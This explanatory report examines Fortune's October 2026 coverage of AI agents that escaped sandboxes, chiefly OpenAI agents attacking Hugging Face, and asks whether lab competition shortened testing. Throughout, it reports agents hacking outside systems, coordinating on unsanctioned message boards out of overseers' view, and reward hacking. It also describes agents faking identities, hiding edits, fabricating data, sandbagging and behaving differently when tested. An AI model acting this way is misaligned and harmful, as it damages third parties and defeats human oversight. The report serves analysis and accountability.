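# Release pressure and security costs in Fortune's October 2026 report on rogue AI agents

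## What did Fortune report about the race to release AI models?

On 16 October 2026, the American business magazine Fortune published a report on why AI agents kept breaking into computer systems they had no permission to enter. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. The agents came from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Beatrice Nolan and Wen Shao (2026), in *AI agents are going rogue*, traced the break-ins to the labs' decisions about how to train and test their models, and traced those decisions partly to competition among the labs, especially between Anthropic and OpenAI.

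A company that expects its rival to release a better model next month has a reason to release its own sooner. This release pressure could lead it to cut short the work left before launch, including safety tests. The security cost of guarding agents includes delay, as well as money, computing power and staff time that the company could have put into improving the model. This account is plausible, but it is harder to establish whether it describes what happened in 2026.

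Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects that calling agents "rogue" treats software as if it had desires, and so excuses the companies that built it. Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, makes a similar complaint about press coverage that describes the models as doing everything and hardly mentions the people who trained and tested them. Nolan and Shao use the word in their headline, but they agree with the critics on substance, writing that the agents did more or less what training had taught them to do. Here, a rogue incident means a case in which an agent took actions its operators had not authorised, and the term implies nothing about motive.

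### How a lab trains and tests an agent

Labs first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of books, articles and web pages, until its output follows the patterns of human writing. This stage, called pretraining, at first produced most of the improvement from one generation of models to the next, and labs improved models further by adding more data. Nolan and Shao report that the returns then began to shrink and freely available human writing started to run out, so the labs came to rely much more on a later stage, reinforcement learning.

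In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the model learns to take the actions that maximise it. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* gives solving a maths problem and fixing a software bug as examples of what might earn the reward. The method suits agents because a computer can often check the result without a human reading every step.

It also has a weakness that researchers have known about for a long time. Suppose a model is asked to repair a faulty program and is rewarded when twenty automatic checks pass. It can fix the fault, or it can leave the fault in place and write a few lines that return the answers needed to pass the checks. Both earn the same reward, and training makes whichever behaviour the model used more likely next time. Earning the reward in a way the developers did not want is called reward hacking. It can happen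 without anyone intending it if the developers don't notice, and the more tasks they run, the smaller the share they can inspect themselves.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and a lab may run one before or after release. A hacking evaluation has to give the agent something to hack, so the lab puts the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep it away from outside systems. Nolan and Shao open with a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped such a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup.

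Monitoring means that software or people check what agents do, during a run or afterwards. Unlike a sandbox, monitoring alone cannot stop an agent; somebody has to read the alarm and act on it in time. A lab can therefore pay for a good deal of monitoring and still have agents get out. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI lab's safety systems are falling behind* on an assessment that found the leading labs better at spotting risky behaviour than at reliably stopping it.

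### What Nolan and Shao wrote about speed and money

Fortune's report discusses speed and money in scattered passages. The passages covered here come from its introduction and first section, "How a model learns to cheat". The section after that, whose subheading begins "The scale and complexity", may include more about testing and cost.

Fortune's strongest wording appears outside the article's text, in the summary shown with it in search results and shared links. According to that summary, researchers blame the labs' training methods "and the race to ship models faster". The headline on the page is milder. It describes the labs' training choices as "a big reason why" agents go rogue and does not mention a race.

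Fortune also reported two decisions that, at least on their face, suggest restraint rather than a race. OpenAI said in late September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns, and in October it paused training on its most advanced systems. Nolan and Shao mention these decisions to show how far worry about control had spread. They don't treat them as evidence about the race, though they plainly are some evidence, since OpenAI held back a model despite pressure to release.

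Fortune reported that, according to "AI researchers", the alarming behaviour follows from specific decisions the leading labs made about training and testing. After a dash, the sentence adds that competition, particularly between Anthropic and OpenAI, motivated those decisions "in part". The reporters do not name the researchers or say how many there were, and it is unclear whether the researchers described this motive or the reporters inferred it. The claim would be well supported if it came from a dozen specialists who had seen labs cut back test plans to meet release dates, but much less so if it were a reasonable inference by two journalists. Saying that competition played a part is also a weak claim, since it affects nearly every decision that two rival companies make.

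A quotation from Maurice Chiodo, an academic researcher, comes next. Nolan and Shao then explain in their own words that the labs came to lean on reinforcement learning because returns were shrinking and text was scarce. They do not give speed as a reason. Both problems would have pushed a lab that wanted better models in the same direction even if it had no rivals.

The best-supported passages concern rewards. Nolan and Shao cite an Anthropic experiment in which a model rewarded for taking shortcuts became more likely to break rules elsewhere. They also cite an argument by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two coauthors that OpenAI's grading gave its agents nothing to lose by cheating. Both passages name their sources and describe a method, but neither covers how long a lab tested a model or what it spent on containing one. This part of the article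 gives no figures for testing time, security staff or budgets, and cites no one inside a lab, named or unnamed, on deadlines.

### The charge of "chasing shiny numbers"

Chiodo is the only named person who comments on the labs' motives. Chiodo is a research professor at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a University of Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. Chiodo told Fortune that the labs are "chasing shiny numbers" rather than safety or responsibility, and said their priorities are to beat benchmarks, score high on tests and prove mathematical results "at any cost whatsoever".

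A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to compare models, and companies often quote their scores when they launch one. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), published the same day as Fortune's report, features Moritz Hardt, who wrote a new book on benchmarks and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. If Hardt is right, the labs' conduct as Chiodo describes it looks worse, because they would be taking risks for scores that do not measure progress well. But broken benchmarks are not evidence of neglected security, since a lab can overvalue a bad test and still keep its agents well contained.

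Chiodo's remark is the judgement of an outside researcher, who has less reason than an employee to protect a lab's reputation but also sees less. Outsiders see launch announcements, published scores and incident reports, but not the internal schedule or the security budget. The remark is too strong if taken literally, since OpenAI had withheld a model on security grounds only weeks before. It is fairer to read it as a claim that labs put scores ahead of safeguards when the two conflict. Someone could test that claim by finding cases where a lab had to choose. GPT-6.1 Astra looks like one such case, and OpenAI chose the safeguard, although its agents had already attacked Hugging Face by then.

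There is a tempting fit between Chiodo's phrase and the July attack. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke out in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, so in a sense they were after a number too. But a score in a launch announcement and a reward inside a training run are different things. To get from one to the other, the lab has to want the high score, train the model on tasks that resemble the test, and so teach it to get the score by whatever route is open. I would not be surprising if labs did this. (The whole sequence runs through training, however, and it would go through just as well at a lab that tested every model for a year and spent lavishly on sandboxes.)

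### From competition to damage

The case against the labs over speed and money depends on showing that competition shortens testing or holds down security spending. It also depends on showing that an agent did damage through a gap that resulted.

Nolan and Shao assert at most that competition affected how the labs test, not how long they test. The newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) covered five new models from the two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in a single issue at the end of September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna around 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 around 28 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol about a day later. These launches are good evidence of a race, but they don't show what, if anything, either company skipped to keep up. Last Week in AI also names safety routing, along with price, as a main selling point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5,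 for instance, passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Competition can therefore also reward safeguards, or at least the ones customers notice, but customers can't see the sandbox in which a lab tests an unreleased agent.

Better evidence on testing time had appeared in July in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), where some testers say they are getting far less time to study models before release. This is stronger evidence than a general remark about motives because the testers are describing their own work, though it is unclear how many testers said this.

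Even if they are right, shorter testing is not a simple explanation for the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened during a safety evaluation. More weeks of the same evaluation in the same sandbox would have given the agents more time to find a way out. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the sandbox or run a less dangerous test first.

The claim about security spending has the least evidence. Nolan and Shao offer none in their introduction or first section, and evidence from other sources shows that safeguards were missing but not why. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports into its agents' attack on Hugging Face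 holds lessons*, concludes that there is no substitute for access controls, which limit the systems a user or program can reach, and network monitoring, which watches the traffic between them. Ordinary companies have used both for decades. If such familiar tools would have helped, the labs can hardly claim that nobody knew what to do, which makes cost a plausible explanation.

Competition is not the only possible explanation for weak security. An OpenAI safety researcher describes a wide divide between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026). A lab could pay well for people who know how to secure a network and people who know what agents are likely to try, and still end up with a leaky sandbox because the two groups seldom work together. More money would not fix that quickly. To show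 that competition held spending down, one would want a record of a manager rejecting an engineer's proposed control because of its price or the launch date.

Nolan and Shao have much stronger evidence for their claim that gaps in containment let agents do damage. The agents left their sandbox, reached the open internet and attacked an outside company. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack that lasted several days while the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Whatever monitoring OpenAI had in place did not end the attack on its first day.

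It is much less clear whether more time or money would have closed the gap. Higgins looks at other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents got into Australian and US government databases, and doubts that anyone had restricted the agents from reaching outside servers. As support, Higgins quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about an "extensive and ongoing review" of agents' internet access during training and evaluation. Cutting off internet access costs little money but probably makes agents less capable, since an agent that never uses the live internet in training gets less practice at working there.

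The UK's AI Security Institute also complicates the argument. It is a government body with no model to sell, yet agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online during its tests as well, Stokel-Walker reported in August in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Release pressure may have shaped the models the institute was testing, and it may have rushed the institute, but it cannot have affected the institute's own containment the way it would a company's.

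Competition can also lead to damage without shortening testing or squeezing security budgets. Breunig points to a job listing in which the OpenAI team that trains its agents describes the intelligence it wants as "persistent" and "proactive". Users dislike a coding agent that gives up early, so labs train agents to keep going. When such an agent is given a hacking task it cannot solve, it keeps going by looking for another way to pass. In this account, the commercial pressure comes from what customers want a product to do, so a lab that delayed every release by six months would still face it. This account also fits best with what Nolan and Shao document about rewards.

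### What the labs had said

Nolan and Shao's introduction and first section include no reply from OpenAI or Anthropic to the charge, but both companies had already responded publicly to the incidents. On 16 September OpenAI conceded that the industry had not solved alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). Ten days earlier its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Fortune (2026) reported his appeal and OpenAI's claim, published the same day, that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. By 2 September Anthropic had joined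 OpenAI in pausing some reinforcement learning, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

OpenAI's statements are about the whole industry and mostly about the future. OpenAI does not admit in them to cutting a particular test short or refusing a particular safeguard. A company can favour a general slowdown without having done either, and a rule that binds everyone is attractive because it would not make the company fall behind its rivals.

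Pachocki also argued for continuing to train more powerful models, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, because defenders need them to protect critical infrastructure and counter rogue agents in real time. By that argument, some of the speed is a security measure. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress generally. If he is right, a lab that skimps on monitoring to move faster will eventually slow its own progress.

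## What harm did the agents cause outside the labs?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 appears to have been the most damaging rogue-agent incident so far, and it is the best documented. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The company described the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood Research published their investigation.

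### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, and a research model it never meant to release. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, so many of the unsolved tasks may have had no solution.

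The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software packages through an internal service. In May, agents in training began using that service to leave one another messages, and by 26 May they had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI writes in its technical report that an internal team saw both kinds of activity in late May. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic took the service offline. OpenAI repaired it, closed the routes it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. It maintains that the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the message board, although its responders had identified the board eight days before the outage investigation began.

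On 8 July agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on it over the next five days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. On 10 July one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. The next day agents were running commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

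METR concluded that the agents were mostly looking for clues about how OpenAI would score the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but their messages show that they expected a scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags days earlier and passed without the attack.

The technical report gives the fullest list of what the agents reached. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which run its live service, and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging platform. They also copied private data and put some of it in public datasets on Hugging Face's site. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets, apparently related to benchmarks,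 among the material reached. Agents also edited one private code repository, but the change never went into a released product.

In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that during the Hugging Face incident, agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and stage the attack, and another to store data. They only read from the other two.

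Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring that uses AI to sort real warnings from noise. It locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion publicly on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own network prompted the investigation that uncovered OpenAI's part in the intrusion. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

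Luck may have helped to end the attack. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once, and METR thinks some outside process probably shut them down. METR's evidence indicates that activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Kahn writes that Hugging Face could overcome the attack only because so many agents disappeared, but the evidence doesn't establish this, and nobody knows whether the company could have stopped all 700.

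According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company cleaned up after the attack by closing the flaws, rebuilding servers, replacing credentials, bringing in outside forensic specialists and reporting the attack to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. Its staff worked around the clock. The commercial AI models they first tried unexpectedly refused to analyse the attack logs, because the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff instead used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, on the company's own machines.

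Outsiders have only partly checked this account. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company excluded the extent of the break-in, so the figures for servers and data come from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them. About a tenth of the agents' activity is missing from the records METR saw, partly because sandboxes had restarted. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

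### Break-ins that came to light later

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the agents already had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests, so they did not have to break out of the test environment. The instructions had told Claude that it was offline.

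The search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened the previous January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic also later reported more harm from one of the first three incidents. In July it had said that agents took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. It later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

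OpenAI started a public list of cases in mid-September, and most of the first six involved no break-in. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one model that left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints and another that invented a citation. But one model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for a California county's earnings figures. When it couldn't find the figures, it made them up.

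The cases added in October were more serious for outsiders. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that all four dated from June and that OpenAI did not learn of three until August or September. OpenAI marked two as critical.

Agents also caused trouble without stealing anything. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents filled DSEWiki, a German wiki for software developers, with messages to one another. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers' figure of about 18,000 includes posts on other sites. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They kept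 posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

| Agent and date (2026) | System reached | Known harm | Delay | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Third parties' systems | Unauthorised access | Over seven months to publication | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April to July | A company's systems and database | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted | Up to four months | Anthropic |
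| Claude Mythos 5, April to July | 15 systems that installed its malicious software, one belonging to a security company | Credentials taken and used to enter the security company's database | Up to four months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic research model, April to July | A company's web application | Unauthorised access, until the model stopped by itself | Up to four months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents, from mid-May | DSEWiki | About 17,000 unwanted posts, deletion work | Nearly four months | SiliconANGLE |
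| OpenAI research model, June | A government statistics website | 24 years of hospital-bed data downloaded past access controls | About four months | Forlini |
| OpenAI model, June | An organisation's live systems | Unauthorised changes | About four months | Forlini |
| GPT-5.6 Sol family, 26 June | A cryptocurrency wallet | Unauthorised payment | Over three months | Forlini |

The harm in these cases varies a good deal. Hospital-bed statistics are probably less sensitive than patients' records, though the website had blocked the agent's first request. OpenAI described the wallet in its report as a funded test wallet, so the sum may have been trivial. Deleting a company's records is worse than either, because the company may not be able to recover them.

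OpenAI has not named the statistics website, so it is unclear whether this case overlaps with the break-ins into Australian and US government databases that Higgins discusses, including one at an Australian Medicare portal. Irregular's tests also led an OpenAI model into a real website. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. The Opus 4.7 incident began with the same kind of coincidence.

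### The UK institute's own incident

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not escape from a sandbox. Over 122 runs, it had seven models try to hack into two simulated computer networks in order to compare the networks. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations.

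Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These numbers are too small to rank the models with much confidence, especially as AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

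AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The institute ended every run within an hour of the alert. It found no resulting real-world harm, but some actions had limited effects. Agents contacted real people, and GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help remove what they left behind. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on someone being vigilant.

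### How long did disclosure take?

Most of the delay in warning the victims in Anthropic's cases came before the company knew of the break-ins, because it had not yet looked for them. It identified the first three incidents on 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

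The wiki case differs because OpenAI knew about it and kept quiet. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the silence lasted weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Reuters reported that the company stayed silent while it was dealing with the reaction to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, a day after the outside researchers published their report, and promised rules for disclosing such cases.

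Those rules produced the September and October disclosures, but they are voluntary, and Forlini notes that OpenAI can still withhold cases. The public cannot tell how many known cases it has left out. A long delay can reflect late discovery rather than concealment, since OpenAI did not discover the wallet payment until September and published it in October.

Stolen credentials may keep working until somebody replaces them, so a company can suffer further harm before it learns that an agent has taken them. Hugging Face could start replacing credentials at once because it had caught the intruders itself. The security company that installed Mythos 5's software had to wait for Anthropic to tell it.

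### Why the counts differ so widely

Fortune has reported more than 100 incidents, Axios has reported tens of thousands of episodes under review, and OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. These figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

OpenAI chose to write up 19 cases from January to 6 October. Some involved behaviour that never reached an outside system, so fewer than 19 were break-ins. In the latest case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports. Because OpenAI selected the cases, the total number of things that went wrong may have been more than 19. AISI's figure of 19 is unrelated and refers to separate actions within one incident.

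OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have together published far fewer than 100 cases. Fortune's total presumably covers more companies, or counts separately some events that the labs group together. How events are grouped can change the total enormously. Most people would call the attack on Hugging Face's systems one incident, but the company recorded more than 17,000 events in it.

An episode under review may turn out to be nothing. The first stage of Anthropic's large scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look, but the second stage ended with only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. Axios' figure is a better measure of how much material someone has to check than of harm.

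METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* defines an incident differently, as a case in which an agent clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intention. METR had collected 44 such cases, starting with a report that covered February and March 2026. A case could qualify even if the agent never touched an outside system. Anthropic's cases might not all qualify, because Claude had been instructed to attack and wrongly told that it was offline.

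The rates, like the totals, are hard to compare. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. But AISI connected every run to the internet and gave the agents a very hard task, whereas Anthropic searched a much larger and more varied collection of tests for cases where access might have been possible. Anthropic's first search also missed one such case.

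### Actual and possible damage

The demonstrated damage was mainly copied private data, taken credentials and hours of cleanup work. Agents also deleted records at one company and changed live systems at another organisation. There is less evidence of outages. The clearest one, on 4 July, hit OpenAI's own package service. Hugging Face apologised for "any disruption" but did not describe an interruption to its site.

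The damage could have been much larger, because developers download models and software from Hugging Face and build them into their own products. An intruder who altered those files could have reached many other companies. The agents had enough access to edit private code. Hugging Face checked its published software and found it clean, and it found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

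The agent Mythos 5 put malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install code, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's automatic security removed the package after about an hour. It could have reached many more machines if it had stayed up for a week, or if the agent had chosen a package name that more people were likely to install.

Hugging Face gave no loss figure in its July disclosure, and neither Anthropic nor AISI estimated the cost of the damage in their first reports. A proper estimate would include staff time, outside specialists, rebuilt servers and any lost business, but most of that information is private. One cost of investigating the incidents is public. METR's team estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days, on credits that OpenAI supplied, to analyse what the agents had done.

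## Has safety testing become shorter?

The damage from the 2026 incidents is fairly well documented. Records of how long labs test their models are much less complete, partly because "testing time" can mean either the days between finishing a model and releasing it or the days that an external evaluator, such as METR or AISI, has to test it. Either period can get shorter while the number of tests rises. It also matters whether the external evaluator tested the version that customers eventually got.

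### Why fewer days need not mean less testing

Computers can run many tests at once. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past sessions, had the new model produce the next step in each, and used software to flag bad behaviour. One person reading them all at ten minutes a task would need more than four working years. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 on the same tasks.

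Labs can also start testing before a model is finished, using copies saved during training, called checkpoints. If later training changes the model only a little, much of that testing still applies. Test results can also carry over between closely related models. OpenAI documented GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card only 19 days after Astra came out, and presumably it could reuse much of its work on Astra.

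But somebody has to devise a test before a computer can run it. For Astra, AISI built a new one based on recent cases of models tampering with real open-source software. The test put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI was still investigating what the result meant when OpenAI released the model.

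Running many automated tests is also less reassuring if the model can do badly on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in secret and concluded that OpenAI would probably be unable to catch this reliably, a problem that running the same tests for another month would not fix.

### The Financial Times report of 2025

Complaints about shorter testing predate the rogue incidents. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says the time fell from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the report that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023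 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. The word "reckless" in its title comes from a current tester.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automation. When another reporter asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety rules. Automation could well explain much of the reduction in testing time. It is a less complete answer to the rest of the complaint, that OpenAI's testing had become less thorough and that the company was putting fewer resources into reducing risks.

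Eight sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and some of them seem to have done the testing themselves. The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 is a single model and OpenAI may have spent unusually long on it. Outside access also did not keep shrinking after the report. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its August 2025 release, though it used the time to study a few dangerous abilities and did not assess the model's alignment.

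### What outside testers got in 2026

The most precise figure for 2026 is the three days that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, had with a near-final version of Astra. For two of those days, it had fast access to a checkpoint with a readable chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do.

Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra, but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, given the limited time and Astra's awareness of being evaluated. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In about 41% of samples at a high effort setting, and about half at the maximum, Astra's reasoning included a remark that it was being evaluated. A model may behave better when it suspects a test.

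This is very direct evidence that the testing time was too short, and OpenAI published it. Extra days would have solved only part of the problem, because Astra would still have recognised many of the tests. But Apollo could have used the time to build more convincing ones.

AISI also ran short of time and wrote that this limited the depth of its analysis. It was checking how easily people could monitor Astra through its reasoning, and it finished four tests in which the model only answered questions. It could not complete the tests in which Astra worked as an agent, which are closest to the rogue incidents. On long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries AISI expected were missing, a problem that more time would not have solved.

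The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed Astra earlier in the year because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes an added step, an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. The whole process may therefore have grown longer while the part involving outsiders stayed very short. One possible reason is that OpenAI kept changing the model during the delay and had a near-final version to share only at the end.

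OpenAI kept correcting the system card after the launch. On 9 September it expanded the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. On 22 September it revised some health scores because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. Neither change is alarming, and publishing corrections is good practice, but the system card was more favorable on launch day than it was a week later.

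With GPT-5.6 Sol, lack of time was probably not the main obstacle. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, though its report of 26 June does not give the number of days. METR tried to estimate how long a software task the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The model cheated so often that the answer depended on how METR treated the cheating:

- about 11 hours if a cheating attempt counted as a failure
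- about 71 hours if METR threw those attempts out
- more than 270 hours if they counted as successes

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It also warned that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour better, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out because the evaluator would need deep access to the lab's internal systems. Without that access, even six months of testing would not be enough.

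Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI fixed a problem with the safeguards meant to stop people using the model for cyberattacks. It said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious bypass they had verified. AISI could not properly check that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Fixing a fault found in testing creates an awkward incentive, because the repaired model is a new version that should be tested again, and by then the launch may be close.

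| Model | Date | Time for outside testers | What they could not settle or did not test | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Six months | Not stated | City AM |
| Newer OpenAI models | April 2025 | Days, sometimes under a week | Not stated | City AM |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks (METR) | Alignment, misuse | METR |
| GPT-5.5 | Before GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Whether the final safeguards worked (AISI) | Transformer |
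| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Not stated | How long a task it could handle (METR) | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Three days (Apollo), "limited" (AISI) | Whether good behaviour in tests meant much, how well people could monitor it as an agent | OpenAI |

METR's four weeks with GPT-5 and Apollo's three days with Astra don't establish that testing has become shorter, because the two evaluators ran different kinds of tests. METR used long software tasks and Apollo tested for deception, and one may need more days than the other. Across the industry, outside reviewers have had anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 working days, so METR's time was near the top of the range and Apollo's was near the bottom. Similar tests by the same evaluator on successive models would be better evidence of a decline.

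### How often the labs release models

Tech Brew (2026) counted more than 20 OpenAI model updates in the year to February 2026, and five major models from Anthropic. OpenAI's rate was about one update every two and a half weeks, so if each had received a four-week outside evaluation, the evaluations would have had to overlap. Many of the updates were presumably too small to need one.

The pace of releases did not slow later in the year. In September, OpenAI released Astra and three other models, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI told reporters at a briefing that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, six days before Astra's release. A safety team may therefore still be finishing its work on one model when the next one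 needs its attention.

Still, release dates are weak evidence of when testing started. A lab with several teams could release a model every two weeks and test each one for three months.

### What staff have said

The resignation in that article was that of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left in September 2026 and wrote in a long public post that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful.

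Coxon had worked at both companies, so his account of the competition is first-hand. But none of the remarks that Nolan quotes mentions a shortened evaluation, and Coxon's research was on training, so he may not have known much about the test schedule.

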